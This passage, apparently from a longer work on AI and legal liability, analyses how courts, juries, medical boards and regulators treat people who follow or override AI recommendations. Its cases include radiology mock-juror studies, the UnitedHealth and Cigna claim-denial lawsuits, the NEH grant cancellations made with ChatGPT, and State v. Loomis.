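Without verdicts to study, researchers have tested how people might judge these cases. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) gave each of 2,000 American adults one of four versions of a case in which a doctor received a treatment recommendation from an AI system. The system recommended either standard or unusual care, the doctor either accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient was harmed in every version.

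Tacconelli and colleagues repeated the test with the ovarian cancer case, using 1,202 Americans, 1,358 Germans and 248 German doctors. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, how far they agreed that other reasonably careful practitioners could have made the same decision. The American averages were:

| Treatment the patient received | On the system's advice | Against the system's advice |
|---|---|---|
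| Standard dose | 5.45 | 5.03 |
| Unusual dose | 5.16 | 4.74 |

Giving the standard dose raised participants' ratings of reasonableness by 0.29 points regardless of the system's recommendation, which is roughly what the law would suggest. Following the system raised the ratings by 0.42 points regardless of the dose, although the grid predicts no effect. When the system recommended the unusual dose, participants thought it about equally reasonable to accept or reject the advice, whereas the grid predicts that accepting it would be much riskier.

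The German doctors also saw little difference between accepting and rejecting unusual advice. This finding is relevant to German courts, which rely on doctors as experts. It also suggests that deference to software isn't limited to people who know little medicine. But the sample was small and came from four university hospitals.

These effects are modest. Every average rating was above the midpoint of the scale, so participants generally leaned towards calling the doctor's decision reasonable, even when it went against both the system and standard practice.

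### Mock jurors and the missed brain bleed

The system's opinion had a larger effect in a 2025 experiment about radiologists by a team that included Michael Bernstein and Grayson Baird of Brown University. In the experiment, 652 people read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed, which left the patient with irreversible brain damage. Another 682 read about a radiologist who missed a lung cancer, and the patient died. Both groups then said whether the radiologist had met the duty of care, and the researchers counted a "no" as siding with the patient.

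The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of five versions of the story. In one there was no AI. In the others a system had either missed the abnormality too or found it, and some participants also learned how often the system was wrong. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* gives the share who sided with the patient:

| Version | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
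|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it; 1% of its all-clears are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI found it; 50% of its alerts are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

When the system found the bleed that the radiologist had missed, the share of participants siding with the patient rose by almost 17 percentage points compared with the version without AI. But when the system also missed the bleed, its agreement did not significantly help the radiologist unless participants were told that its all-clears were rarely wrong.

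Telling people that half of the system's alerts were false removed the penalty in the brain bleed case but made only a small difference in the cancer case. Bernstein explains the effect in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) by saying that people tend to think of AI as "magic" and are more sympathetic to radiologists once they know it makes mistakes. That seems plausible, but it doesn't show that jurors who hear the error rates judge the radiologist more accurately.

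If half of the alerts are false, a patient with an alert has an even chance of a brain bleed, which is a very good reason to look at the scan again. A radiologist can't simply trust every alert at that rate, but the rate is a fairly weak excuse for dismissing one.

The figure for all-clears can mislead too. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 scans show a bleed. A system flags 20 scans, 10 of which show a bleed, and clears the other 980, which include the 10 bleeds it missed. Half of its alerts are false and about 1 per cent of its all-clears are wrong (10/980), which matches both figures given to the mock jurors. Yet the system missed half of the bleeds. A lawyer could truthfully tell the jury that the system's all-clears are 99 per cent reliable, but the jury also needs to know what share of bleeds it finds.

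### Reading the scan twice

Bernstein's team then tested whether the radiologist's working method made a difference. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 participants read about a 50-year-old who came to an emergency department with acute neurological symptoms. The system correctly flagged a bleed on the brain scan, but the radiologist saw none. The patient received a clot-dissolving drug, which is dangerous for someone who is bleeding, and suffered irreversible brain damage.

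In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, with the system's result already displayed. In the other, the radiologist read it first without the result and then again with it. About 75 per cent of participants (106 of 142) sided with the patient in the single-reading version, compared with 53 per cent (74 of 140) in the double-reading version.

The radiologist made the same mistake in both versions of the experiment, and the patient was no better off with a second reading. *When AI Flags a Brain Bleed and the Radiologist Disagrees, Jurors Notice* (2026) suggests that a second reading signals diligence and independent judgment, though the experiment did not test why it helped. Diligence seems the better explanation, since the radiologist in the single-reading version had also shown independent judgment by overriding the machine.

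If the radiologist writes down a first reading made without the system, it can also be used in court as evidence of what the radiologist thought before seeing the system's answer. Neither Uber nor the Kentucky detective could offer such evidence. Double reading takes more time, and according to AJMC (2026), nobody knows yet whether it would also reduce liability when the system fails to flag an abnormality.

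### What the experiments leave out

The participants read a short story and answered on their own, whereas real jurors hear experts for both sides, watch lawyers cross-examine them, and have to agree with one another. Doctors win most American malpractice trials, but more than half of the participants sided with the patient even in the versions without AI. The stories probably left out much of what usually helps the defence, so the differences between versions are more informative than the percentages.

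Even those differences could grow or shrink in a real trial. If a court drew twelve jurors at random from people like those in the brain bleed experiment, a majority would initially favour the patient on about 56 per cent of juries with no AI in the case, and on about 92 per cent if a system had found the bleed. If juries usually end up where their first majority stood, a 17-point gap between individuals would grow to 36 points between verdicts. But a good expert might persuade most jurors that the bleed was nearly invisible, and the gap could disappear.

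The radiology stories are also all about missed abnormalities. None involves a radiologist who accepted a false alert and sent a healthy patient for a biopsy. The results therefore show that overriding a correct alert looks bad afterwards, but not whether following the system is safer overall. Trials that give clinicians deliberately wrong advice measure instead how often they notice the error.

Doctors may still respond to the risk of being sued. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that Bernstein worries about "defensive medicine". A radiologist who thinks an alert is false may order another scan because it is the easiest protection against a lawsuit. The extra scan makes the patient anxious, and somebody has to pay for it. Some extra scans will find real bleeds, though, so not all of this caution is wasted.

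### What medical boards expect

State medical boards license doctors and can discipline them even if no patient has sued or a malpractice court has ruled in the doctor's favor. In *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice* (2024), the boards' national federation, the FSMB, holds the physician "ultimately responsible for the use of AI" and accountable for any harm that results.

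Under the guidance, a doctor who follows the system's advice should be ready to give a rationale. Following it without one may fall below the standard of care, "no matter how positive the outcome". The guidance is much stricter than the grid, under which a doctor who gives standard treatment on a computer's recommendation does not risk liability. It is closer to the public-law rule that officials must use their own judgment even when the recommendation is correct.

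The Federation of State Medical Boards says a doctor who rejects a diagnostic system's advice should write down why and be prepared to defend the decision. It adds that the reason should generally be that following the advice would not have met the standard of care. Taken literally, this is an odd requirement, since two treatments are often both acceptable and a doctor may prefer one because the patient does. Doctors would generally have to call a reasonable recommendation substandard in order to depart from it.

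The Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB) accepts that doctors may use systems whose workings nobody can follow in detail. It doesn't expect doctors to explain each step of the calculation, but it says they should offer a reasonable interpretation of how the system reached its output and explain why acting on it meets the standard of care. Doctors can address the standard of care by comparing the advice with the patient's symptoms and test results, but they may end up guessing how the system reached it.

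JD Supra points out that the report is not binding, although the Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB) represents 71 boards that do have power over doctors. In 2026 the FSMB asked a new workgroup to draft recommendations on AI tools, especially those that perform clinical functions with little or no direct physician supervision (FSMB, 2026). A rule that every doctor must have a rationale is hard to apply to those tools, because there may be no doctor to ask for one.

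### The non-discrimination rule

Federal law also covers tools that work worse for some groups of patients. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. In 2024 the federal health department issued a rule applying this ban to "patient care decision support tools", a term that includes AI and paper flowcharts. The rule as issued required providers to make reasonable efforts to find out which of their tools use characteristics such as race, sex, age or disability as inputs, and then to reduce the risk of discrimination from those tools.

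For example, doctors for years used a common formula for kidney function that gave Black patients a higher estimate than other patients with the same blood test result. As with the medical school's admissions program, nobody could have spotted the problem from one person's result, so the rule makes most sense as a duty on the hospital when it chooses and monitors its tools.

### The FDA and software that a doctor can check

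The FDA regulates the software rather than the doctor, but its rules depend partly on whether a doctor can review the output. Since 2016 a federal statute has exempted some decision support software from regulation as a medical device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains the four conditions. The software must

- not analyse medical images, signals from diagnostic tests or patterns such as heart traces,
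- display or analyse medical information,
- support or provide recommendations to a health professional, and
- let that professional independently review the basis for the recommendations, so that they need not rely primarily on them.

The first condition excludes the systems in the radiology experiments. Software that analyzes a scan for bleeding is a device, no matter how clearly it displays the reasons for its output.

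For other software, the fourth condition is the most relevant to automation bias. According to the CITI Program, the FDA recommends that the software or its labelling describe the intended patients, the required inputs, how the developer tested it and its known limitations. A doctor treating a child could then notice, for instance, that the developer had validated the tool on adults.

The FDA issued revised guidance on 6 January 2026 and replaced it on 29 January. AGG's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator* reports that the FDA wants clinicians to review software recommendations independently because of the risk of automation bias, especially when time is short. The National Law Review adds that the FDA will consider time pressure and the level of automation when it decides whether a doctor can really review the basis for a recommendation.

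In one of the FDA's examples, a program predicts a patient's risk of future heart trouble from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test. The FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules against this program. If the same program predicts heart trouble within the next 24 hours, the agency regulates it as a device. The inputs may be just as easy to read in the second case, but the doctor has less time to think about them.

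The guidance is not binding and does not say what a doctor must do to avoid liability, but it may still matter as evidence. If a program had a page showing the basis for its recommendation and the doctor never opened it, the patient's lawyer could argue that a careful doctor would have. The exemption also makes the doctor's check more important, because the agency has left the software unregulated on the assumption that somebody can catch its mistakes.

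### Who else should pay

Doctors think they carry too much of this risk. Bettelheim cites research from Johns Hopkins University in which people consistently held physicians more liable than the vendors, the regulators or the health systems that adopted the technology. Many American hospital doctors are independent contractors, so a patient can't always sue the hospital as the doctor's employer. The hospital could still be negligent itself if it chose a poor system.

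In November 2026 the American Medical Association called for federal and state laws to protect physicians when an AI product injures a patient even though they used it as intended. It wants developers to carry liability insurance and publish performance data. It also wants hospitals and others that require doctors to use a particular product to be responsible for its harmful errors. Requiring hospitals to pay in those cases seems fair, because a doctor who must use a system and can't see that it is working from an outdated diagnosis would struggle to prevent the injury.

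The broader shield would depend on what "as intended" means. Hogan Lovells advises companies to state in their marketing and training that their tools assist independent medical judgment and do not replace it. If using a tool as intended includes exercising that judgment, a doctor who approved its output unread would not be protected, and the court would again have to decide how much checking was enough. The shield would protect that doctor if intended use only means entering the right data and acting on the answer.

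## Insurance doctors who sign automated denials: UnitedHealth and Cigna

Health insurers employ doctors, called medical directors, to decide whether to pay for care. These doctors rarely meet the patient, and people who sue over a denial usually rely on the terms of the insurance rather than on the malpractice rules for treating doctors. UnitedHealth and Cigna both told their members that clinicians would make these decisions, but patients in two proposed class actions allege that software made them. Neither case has reached trial, but in 2025 the judges let part of each go ahead, largely because of what the insurers had promised.

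### Where the software enters

American health insurance generally covers only medically necessary care, and the insurer decides what qualifies. It may decide before treatment, during a stay in a facility or after the bill arrives.

UnitedHealth sells Medicare Advantage plans, in which a private insurer provides the benefits of Medicare, the federal programme mainly for people over 65. The plans cover post-acute care, such as rehabilitation in a skilled nursing facility after a hospital stay. Medicare pays for such a facility only while the patient needs daily skilled care that in practice requires an inpatient stay, so the insurer has to keep checking the patient's progress.

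UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth does this checking with the help of a program called nH Predict, which compares the patient with similar past patients and estimates, among other things, how long the stay will last. Potter (2026) reports in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* that the program's database covers about six million patients. Such a forecast can be accurate on average and still be wrong about a particular 90-year-old who is recovering slowly.

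Cigna's system, PxDx, is much simpler. It compares the procedure on a bill with the patient's diagnosis and flags combinations that Cigna's rules do not accept. A medical director can then sign the denials in batches. Cigna (2025) denies that PxDx is an "algorithm", but the label matters little if the plan promised a doctor's decision.

### Time per claim and targets for staff

The best-known evidence of rubber-stamping comes from the news organisation ProPublica. As InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* recounts, ProPublica cited documents showing that Cigna's doctors used PxDx to deny over 300,000 requests for payment in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. That average could conceal only a little careful work. Even if the doctors had spent all 100 hours on one claim in every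 hundred, each of those claims would have received only two minutes.

In one second, a doctor may be able to confirm that two codes do not match, but cannot open the patient's file and find out whether there was a good reason for the test. Cigna called the report "misleading and inflammatory" and said the lawsuits were based on a misunderstanding of how PxDx works. It has also said publicly that the review does not deny anyone care because it happens after treatment, although a patient may still get the bill.

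The evidence about UnitedHealth concerns incentives rather than time. According to Potter, a former insurance executive who now criticises the industry, internal documents set a 2023 target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1 per cent of the days nH Predict projected, and staff who missed it risked discipline. On a 20-day forecast, 1 per cent is about five hours. Even if the target applied to an average across many patients, an employee could not often extend stays beyond the forecast without missing it.

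UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) gives a different account, in which about 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, follow patients' progress and may approve coverage but not deny it. If a coordinator cannot tell whether care is necessary, one of about 122 medical directors reviews the patient's records and decides. UnitedHealth says these doctors apply Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying on nH Predict, and that the tool is meant to help plan the patient's discharge.

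But UnitedHealth also says that coordinators use the forecast to help decide when to review a stay. The program can therefore affect coverage even if no medical director ever sees its output. Suppose each review carries a 10 per cent chance of wrongly denying a patient who still needs care. Reviewing the patient four times instead of once raises the chance of losing coverage too early from 10 per cent to about 34 per cent. Medicare requires periodic assessments anyway, and UnitedHealth says that the coordinator's clinical judgment determines the schedule, so the program's effect on reviews depends on how closely coordinators followed the forecast.

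### What a 90 per cent reversal rate shows

The plaintiffs allege that patients who appeal UnitedHealth's denials win more than 90 per cent of the time. Many people have since wrongly quoted this as the program's error rate. Potter reports that, according to the complaint, only about 0.2 per cent of patients appeal. At those rates, out of 100,000 denials, 200 patients would appeal and 180 would win. Nobody would have reviewed the other 99,800 denials, so the true error rate could be anything from about 0.2 per cent to nearly 100 per cent.

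People who appeal probably have stronger cases than most, which would make the reversal rate too high as an estimate for all denials. But some of the patients who most need care may be too ill to appeal. A reversal also doesn't always mean that the first reviewer was careless, since the patient may have sent in new records. The plaintiffs themselves allege that UnitedHealth pays claims that get far enough in the appeals process in order to keep them out of court, which would mean that some denials were reversed for legal rather than medical reasons.

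UnitedHealth Group also disputes the number, and its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) suggests that the number describes Medicare Advantage insurers in general. Potter reports that those insurers denied 3.2 million prior authorisation requests in 2023. Patients appealed about 12 per cent of the denials and won more than 80 per cent of the appeals. If every reversal corrected a mistake, at least about 9.6 per cent of the denials were wrong (0.12 × 0.8). This appeal rate is 60 times the other one, so the two can hardly describe the same kind of denial.

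A better method would be to have independent doctors review a random sample of denials. With a sample of 300, they could estimate the error rate to within about six percentage points. A high reversal rate is still relevant to what the insurer should have done, because a company that loses most appeals has good reason to check its other denials.

### Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth

Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. Potter reports that UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. His estate and other members sued in Minnesota in November 2023.

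Medicare patients must normally complete a four-level appeals process before suing, and none of the plaintiffs had. Judge John Tunheim excused them from this requirement in the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025). The plaintiffs alleged that UnitedHealth issued a new denial whenever a patient won an appeal, and paid the few claims that neared the end of the process. If that was true, practically nobody could finish it.

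Tunheim then dismissed five of the plaintiffs' seven claims, which alleged bad faith, unjust enrichment and violations of consumer and insurance statutes in Oregon, Minnesota and California. The Medicare Act overrides state law on subjects that federal Medicare standards cover, including how insurers make coverage decisions. To decide the dismissed claims, the court would have had to apply state standards to judge whether UnitedHealth had acted reasonably.

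The claims for breach of contract and of the implied duty of good faith survived. UnitedHealth's coverage documents stated that its "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians make decisions" on members' care, and did not mention artificial intelligence. Tunheim could compare that statement with what UnitedHealth did without judging whether any denial was medically right. The case therefore depends on who made the decisions, much as a dispute under Article 22 of the GDPR does. A badly reasoned denial might not breach the contract if a doctor really made it.

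The promise is a fairly weak basis for a duty to review carefully. "Clinical services staff" presumably includes nurses, so the sentence does not clearly promise a doctor in every case. The promise also protects members only while it remains in the documents, and an insurer could replace it next year with a sentence saying that software helps make decisions.

### What UnitedHealth has to disclose

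UnitedHealth wanted to begin with the narrow question of whether nH Predict had replaced doctors in the named plaintiffs' cases. Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins refused, and in March 2026 ordered much broader disclosure. Under the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), UnitedHealth must hand over

- policies and training materials on post-acute claims in skilled nursing facilities, going back to January 2017,
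- documents on what nH Predict was for, including whether its designers meant it to supplant doctors' decisions,
- projected savings on post-acute claims from buying naviHealth,
- performance evaluations, pay and disciplinary records for the coordinators and medical directors who make post-acute care recommendations,
- records of the company's AI Review Board about nH Predict, and
- the names of the staff involved in ending coverage for 300 members of the proposed class.

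UnitedHealth does not have to produce the source code, or the data, rules and medical guidelines behind the program. The code would show how nH Predict calculated 17 days, but the training materials and pay records are more useful to the plaintiffs because they are more likely to show whether staff felt free to disagree.

Elkins wanted records from before UnitedHealth adopted the program in July 2019, partly because a Senate investigation found that the company's denial rate for post-acute claims more than doubled afterwards. The increase suggests that nH Predict contributed to denials, but UnitedHealth brought in naviHealth's staff at the same time as the software, and stricter reviewers alone could have raised the rate. The older records may help to separate the effect of the software from that of the staff.

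The documents will not be public, as ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit* notes. UnitedHealth also got more time to produce them, first until 29 April and then beyond that date.

In August 2026 UnitedHealth asked, in its *Defendants' Motion to Amend* (2026), to add the filed rate doctrine as a defence. The doctrine generally stops courts from awarding damages that would in effect change a price filed with a regulator. It matters here because of how the plaintiffs measure their loss. *Plaintiffs' Response to Motion to Amend* (2026) describes a theory that members overpaid for their insurance because UnitedHealth used nH Predict to deny claims. On that theory, the plaintiffs might not have to prove that each denial was wrong, since a member who paid for a clinician to decide but had a program decide instead would have lost something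 even if the denial was correct.

Elkins allowed the new defence on 1 September and told the parties to propose new dates for the rest of the case, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Minute Entry* (2026). The court's earlier *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask for class certification and set the case to be ready for trial in December 2027. No court has yet found that nH Predict denied anyone care.

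### Kisting-Leung v. Cigna

The Cigna plaintiffs belong to plans governed by ERISA, the federal law on employee benefits. The plans allegedly stated that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. Cigna argued that a medical director had made each decision, because the complaint itself described doctors using PxDx to deny claims.

In the *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), Judge Dale Drozd of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California held that Cigna could not read the plan as letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He reached this conclusion even under the deferential standard that courts often apply to an administrator's reading of its own plan. The claim that Cigna had breached its duties as the plan's administrator could therefore proceed.

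Drozd also let a claim proceed under California's Unfair Competition Law, based on a state statute that allows only a licensed doctor or other competent health professional to deny care as medically unnecessary. On the facts alleged, the algorithm made the denials, and Drozd thought doctors who spent 1.2 seconds on a request could not even oversee the algorithm. Cigna argued that ERISA overrides this claim, but ERISA has an exception for state laws that regulate insurance. The Medicare Act's exception is much narrower, which helps explain why a California statute could be used against Cigna but not against UnitedHealth.

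Drozd dismissed the plaintiffs' claim for unpaid benefits because they had not identified the plan terms that covered their treatments, but he allowed them to try again. He also found no real dispute that PxDx had never processed the bills of three of the six plaintiffs, including Suzanne Kisting-Leung. A Cigna medical officer stated that every PxDx denial produces a particular letter, and these three had no such letters. Like people arrested after a face search, patients may not know which system was involved, so they can easily sue over the wrong one.

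The main remedy at stake for the remaining plaintiffs is an order requiring Cigna to change how it handles claims. Cigna filed its answer in May 2025, and in September 2026 Potter described the company as still fighting the case.

### Medicare's rule and SB 1120

Federal rules require Medicare Advantage insurers to base decisions about medical necessity on the individual patient, including the patient's medical history, the treating doctor's recommendations and the clinical notes. Before an insurer denies coverage on medical grounds, a doctor or other appropriate professional with relevant expertise must review the proposed denial. In February 2024 the agency that runs Medicare explained that insurers may use software to predict the length of a stay but may not end coverage based on the prediction alone.

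If the allegations about nH Predict are true, UnitedHealth would have trouble meeting that standard. But federal rules on coverage decisions are also why Tunheim dismissed most of the Lokken claims. The Medicare agency is mainly responsible for enforcing those rules, and the patients can now argue only about a sentence in their coverage documents.

California's SB 1120, the Physicians Make Decisions Act, took effect in January 2025. It bars AI tools from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity, and leaves that decision to a licensed doctor or other competent professional. That person must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances. The tool must also use information about the individual and may not rely solely on group data, so a forecast based only on similar patients would be a problem.

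The Act probably cannot help the members in Lokken, because the Medicare Act would override it in the same way as the other state statutes. State insurance law also generally does not reach employers that pay their workers' medical claims themselves and hire a company such as Cigna only to administer the plan.

### Does a doctor's decision help without more time?

California already required a licensed professional to make these denials when Cigna's doctors were allegedly signing nearly one a second. A rule about who decides therefore changes little if a signature satisfies it. SB 1120 improves on that rule by specifying what the doctor must consider, but it sets no minimum time, and a doctor can claim to have considered a file they barely opened.

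If regulators enforced the duty to consider each patient's history, reviewing claims would cost insurers much more. At five minutes each, Cigna's 300,000 denials would have taken 25,000 hours, or about 75 doctors working full time for the two months. At an assumed $150 an hour, a 1.2-second review costs the insurer 5 cents and a five-minute review costs $12.50. For many cheap tests, the insurer would no longer save enough to justify contesting the bill.

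Patients might therefore gain more from denials that insurers never issue than from mistakes that doctors catch. However, insurers would also cover some unnecessary tests, and members would pay for them through higher premiums. That tradeoff seems reasonable for small bills. It is harder to judge for long stays in nursing facilities, which cost enough that an insurer would still issue many denials after paying for a proper review.

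More time would also do little for a reviewer whose pay or job depends on agreeing with the forecast. Evidence on incentives could therefore matter as much in Lokken as evidence on time, although the plaintiffs may soon be able to estimate how long the doctors had for each review. If each of the 122 medical directors works 1,800 hours a year, together they have about 220,000 hours, enough for 440,000 reviews of half an hour or 4.4 million of three minutes. UnitedHealth has agreed to disclose how many notices ending coverage it issued, which would give the plaintiffs a starting point, though the same doctors also review cases for other insurers.

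## Officials and judges who adopt a machine's answer: the humanities grants and Loomis

UnitedHealth's members can argue about who ended their coverage because the company had told them that clinicians would decide. People who challenge a government decision seldom need such a promise, since a statute usually specifies which official must make the decision. On 7 May 2026, in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, Judge Colleen McMahon declared the cancellation of more than 1,400 federal grants unlawful. Two government employees had used ChatGPT to help select the grants for cancellation. McMahon harshly criticized how they used it, but none of her three holdings sets a standard for checking a machine's answers.

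### The prompt and the spreadsheet

Congress created the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) in 1965 to support research, museums, archives and public education. Its chair awards the grants, normally after expert panels, staff and a council of mostly private citizens have assessed the application. Adam Wolfson, a senior NEH official, testified that chairs follow the council's advice more than 90 per cent of the time. McMahon did not object to this deference, which comes after several people who know the subject have read the proposal.

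In January 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to end grants connected with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), as far as the law allowed. Staff at the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) rated the connection of each grant awarded under President Biden to DEI and related subjects as high, medium, low or not applicable. In March, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh arrived from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a White House body set up to cut spending. Neither had worked in government or assessed a humanities project before.

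Fox wanted to find more grants to cancel among those that staff had marked "not applicable". He gave ChatGPT the short description of each grant and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" The answer had to be yes or no, followed by an explanation, in under 120 characters. Fox did not define DEI and admitted he was unsure how ChatGPT interpreted the term. Neither man looked at the grant applications.

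The machine's answer was yes for a whaling museum's new exhibition, old recordings of Boston Pops concerts and the restoration of a Dutch colonial house in Albany. It was also yes for a history of how the plastics industry influenced city building codes, and the explanation for that answer mentioned no disadvantaged group. The words "at all" in the question made such answers likely, because almost any humanities project has some connection with culture or identity.

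Fox copied the explanations word for word into a spreadsheet column headed "DEI Rationale" and combined them with the staff's ratings to produce lists of grants to cancel. About 1,477 grants went on the lists, and only about 40 from the Biden years were kept.

The lists went to Michael McDonald, the NEH's acting chairman, who did not know that ChatGPT had produced the explanations. He still noticed problems, and in an email on 1 April he told Fox that a project should keep its funding if the stated rationale showed no DEI component. But he also accepted that "it's your decision", and Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his advice. DOGE then drafted the termination letters, typed McDonald's signature and sent them from an address outside the NEH.

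McDonald found errors and had the legal authority to correct them, but in practice he could not override DOGE, so he was not a rubber stamp in the usual sense. Fox had the power to correct errors but, so far as the evidence shows, did not look for any.

### Three holdings

McMahon granted summary judgment to the grant holders on three grounds, the first being that DOGE lacked authority. Congress had given control over the grants to the NEH's chairperson, and no statute gave DOGE any. McDonald testified that he had made the final decision, but the judge thought the emails showed otherwise and called his signature a "fig leaf". This resembles the English gravel case, *Lavender*, in which one minister let another make his decision. DOGE, rather than ChatGPT, had taken over the chairperson's decision, so the result on this ground would have been the same if Fox and Cavanaugh had read every application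 carefully.

The second ground was free speech. A new administration may set lawful priorities for future grants. But the NEH funds other people's scholarship rather than the government's own message, so it may not withdraw a grant because officials dislike its viewpoint or associate it with the previous president. Cancelling a grant because it was labelled as promoting DEI is viewpoint discrimination even if the label was wrong.

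The third was equal protection. Fox had searched the grant descriptions for words such as "tribal", "immigrant" and "gay". In hundreds of cases, ChatGPT's explanation for a DEI label was essentially the race, sex or other protected trait of the people the project was about. For example, a discussion series about Chinese American veterans got the label, while a programme for veterans in West Texas did not.

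Equal protection claims normally require proof of intent, which would be hard to find if a model had produced only a score. Here ChatGPT gave a written reason for each label, and Fox adopted it. McMahon held that AI-generated classifications count as the government's own under the Constitution when the government adopts them in its official actions. ChatGPT's explanation may not accurately describe how the model reached its answer, but that hardly matters once an official has used it as the reason for a decision.

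These holdings do not establish how carefully an agency must check an AI recommendation. The claimants came closest to raising that question when they argued that the terminations were arbitrary under the Administrative Procedure Act because nobody had considered the grants individually. McMahon did not decide that claim, since the claimants had already won and her power to hear it was in doubt.

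Even a careful review would not have made the terminations lawful. One grant supported a documentary about the Colfax massacre, an attack on Black people during Reconstruction. Fox testified that the grant was rightly labelled DEI because the film focused on a single race. If he had read the whole application and then cancelled the grant for that reason, the case against the government would have been even clearer.

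### What the missing review proved

The lack of checking did matter as evidence. The government argued that ChatGPT was responsible for any sorting by viewpoint, and Fox called its answers an "intermediary step". McMahon replied that DOGE had chosen the tool, written the prompt and set the criterion. She added that neither the government nor Fox could identify a case in which Fox had disagreed with a DEI label and spared the grant.

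The absence of any recorded rejection is quite strong evidence that Fox was not checking the labels, because the government cancelled 1,057 grants as DEI. Suppose only 5 per cent of those labels were wrong and Fox, if he was checking, would notice one wrong label in five. He would then have rejected about 11 labels on average (1,057 × 0.05 × 0.2), and the chance of rejecting none would be about 1 in 40,000.

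A reviewer's adoption of the machine's answer is weaker evidence of deference if the two tend to agree anyway. Fox defended several of the labels under oath, including one on a film about Jewish women forced into slave labour during the Holocaust, so some of his agreement may have been sincere. That explanation is less convincing for the whaling museum.

The lack of individual review also led to a broader remedy. The government opposed a class action, arguing that the court would have to examine each grant separately. McMahon answered that DOGE had not examined them separately, and that a single process applied to everyone could be unlawful in every case. She ordered the government to rescind all the termination notices, but not to pay out the grants immediately.

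The grant holders could prove how DOGE had worked because they obtained the prompts and spreadsheets. The government at first produced 27 documents, none of which showed any use of AI, and handed over about 3,700 more after a court order. *When “The Devil Made Me Do It” Is Not a Defense*, the law firm Sidley's advice to companies, treats it as a red flag if reviewers never disagree with the software, and warns that prompts and outputs may become evidence. A company could respond by having staff occasionally override the software for show, so a court would do better to ask why a reviewer disagreed in some cases and not in others than to count the overrides.

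The ruling's weakest point on appeal would probably be jurisdiction. In 2025 the Supreme Court issued emergency orders suggesting that some disputes over cancelled grants belong in the Court of Federal Claims, which mainly awards money. McMahon thought those orders did not cover constitutional claims or claims that officials had acted without authority. An appeals court that disagreed could overturn the ruling without addressing AI.

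### A risk score that nobody in court could examine

Fox could have opened the grant applications, but the judge who sentenced Eric Loomis in La Crosse, Wisconsin, in 2013 had no way to check how the software that rated his risk of reoffending had reached its result. Prosecutors had linked Loomis to a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part, but pleaded guilty to fleeing an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The judge's presentence report included results from COMPAS, a commercial risk-assessment program, which rated Loomis high risk on all three of its scales. The judge cited the risk assessment, among other reasons, in ruling out probation, and sentenced Loomis to six years in prison followed by five under supervision.

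The company behind COMPAS treated the program's weighting of factors as a trade secret, much as SCHUFA did with its own scoring in Germany. Loomis argued that this violated his right to due process because he could not check the score's accuracy. He also objected that the score described people like him rather than him individually, and that the program used his sex as a factor.

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected all three arguments. Loomis could check the inputs, which came from his criminal record and his own answers. He had also seen the same report as the judge, unlike defendants in earlier cases whose judges had relied on information kept from them. But they had equal access only because neither could see how the program worked. Checking the inputs would reveal a wrong conviction date but not a factor that the program weighted badly.

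A better argument for allowing the score is that judges have always had to guess whether an offender will commit more crimes, and nobody can inspect how they weigh the factors either. If the program predicts this better than judges do, banning the score could make sentences less accurate. But that depends on how accurate the program is for the people being sentenced, and no one had completed a study validating COMPAS for Wisconsin.

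The court imposed limits instead. A judge may not use the score to decide whether to imprison someone or how long the sentence should be. The score may help a judge decide whether an offender can live safely under supervision in the community, but it may not be the determining factor. The judge must also give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Any report containing a COMPAS score must warn the judge in writing that

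- trade secrecy prevents disclosure of how the program calculates its scores,
- the scores identify groups of high-risk offenders, not particular high-risk individuals,
- the program compares offenders with a national sample and had not been validated for Wisconsin,
- some studies have questioned whether it disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk, and
- its makers designed it to help the corrections department, not for sentencing.

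Loomis's sentence stood, partly because the trial judge said later that it would have been the same without the score. The judge may well have been right, but people are not very good at knowing what they would have decided without a piece of information. A judge could provide better evidence by writing down a provisional sentence before looking at the score, like the radiologist who reads a scan before seeing the software's result.

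Chief Justice Patience Roggensack wrote separately to stress that judges may consider COMPAS but may not rely on it. This distinction is hard to apply, because a judge who lets the score change a sentence is relying on it to some extent, and there is little point in considering a score that can never change one. In 2017 the US Supreme Court declined to hear the case, which left the Wisconsin ruling in place without endorsing it.

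### Why a warning may not help

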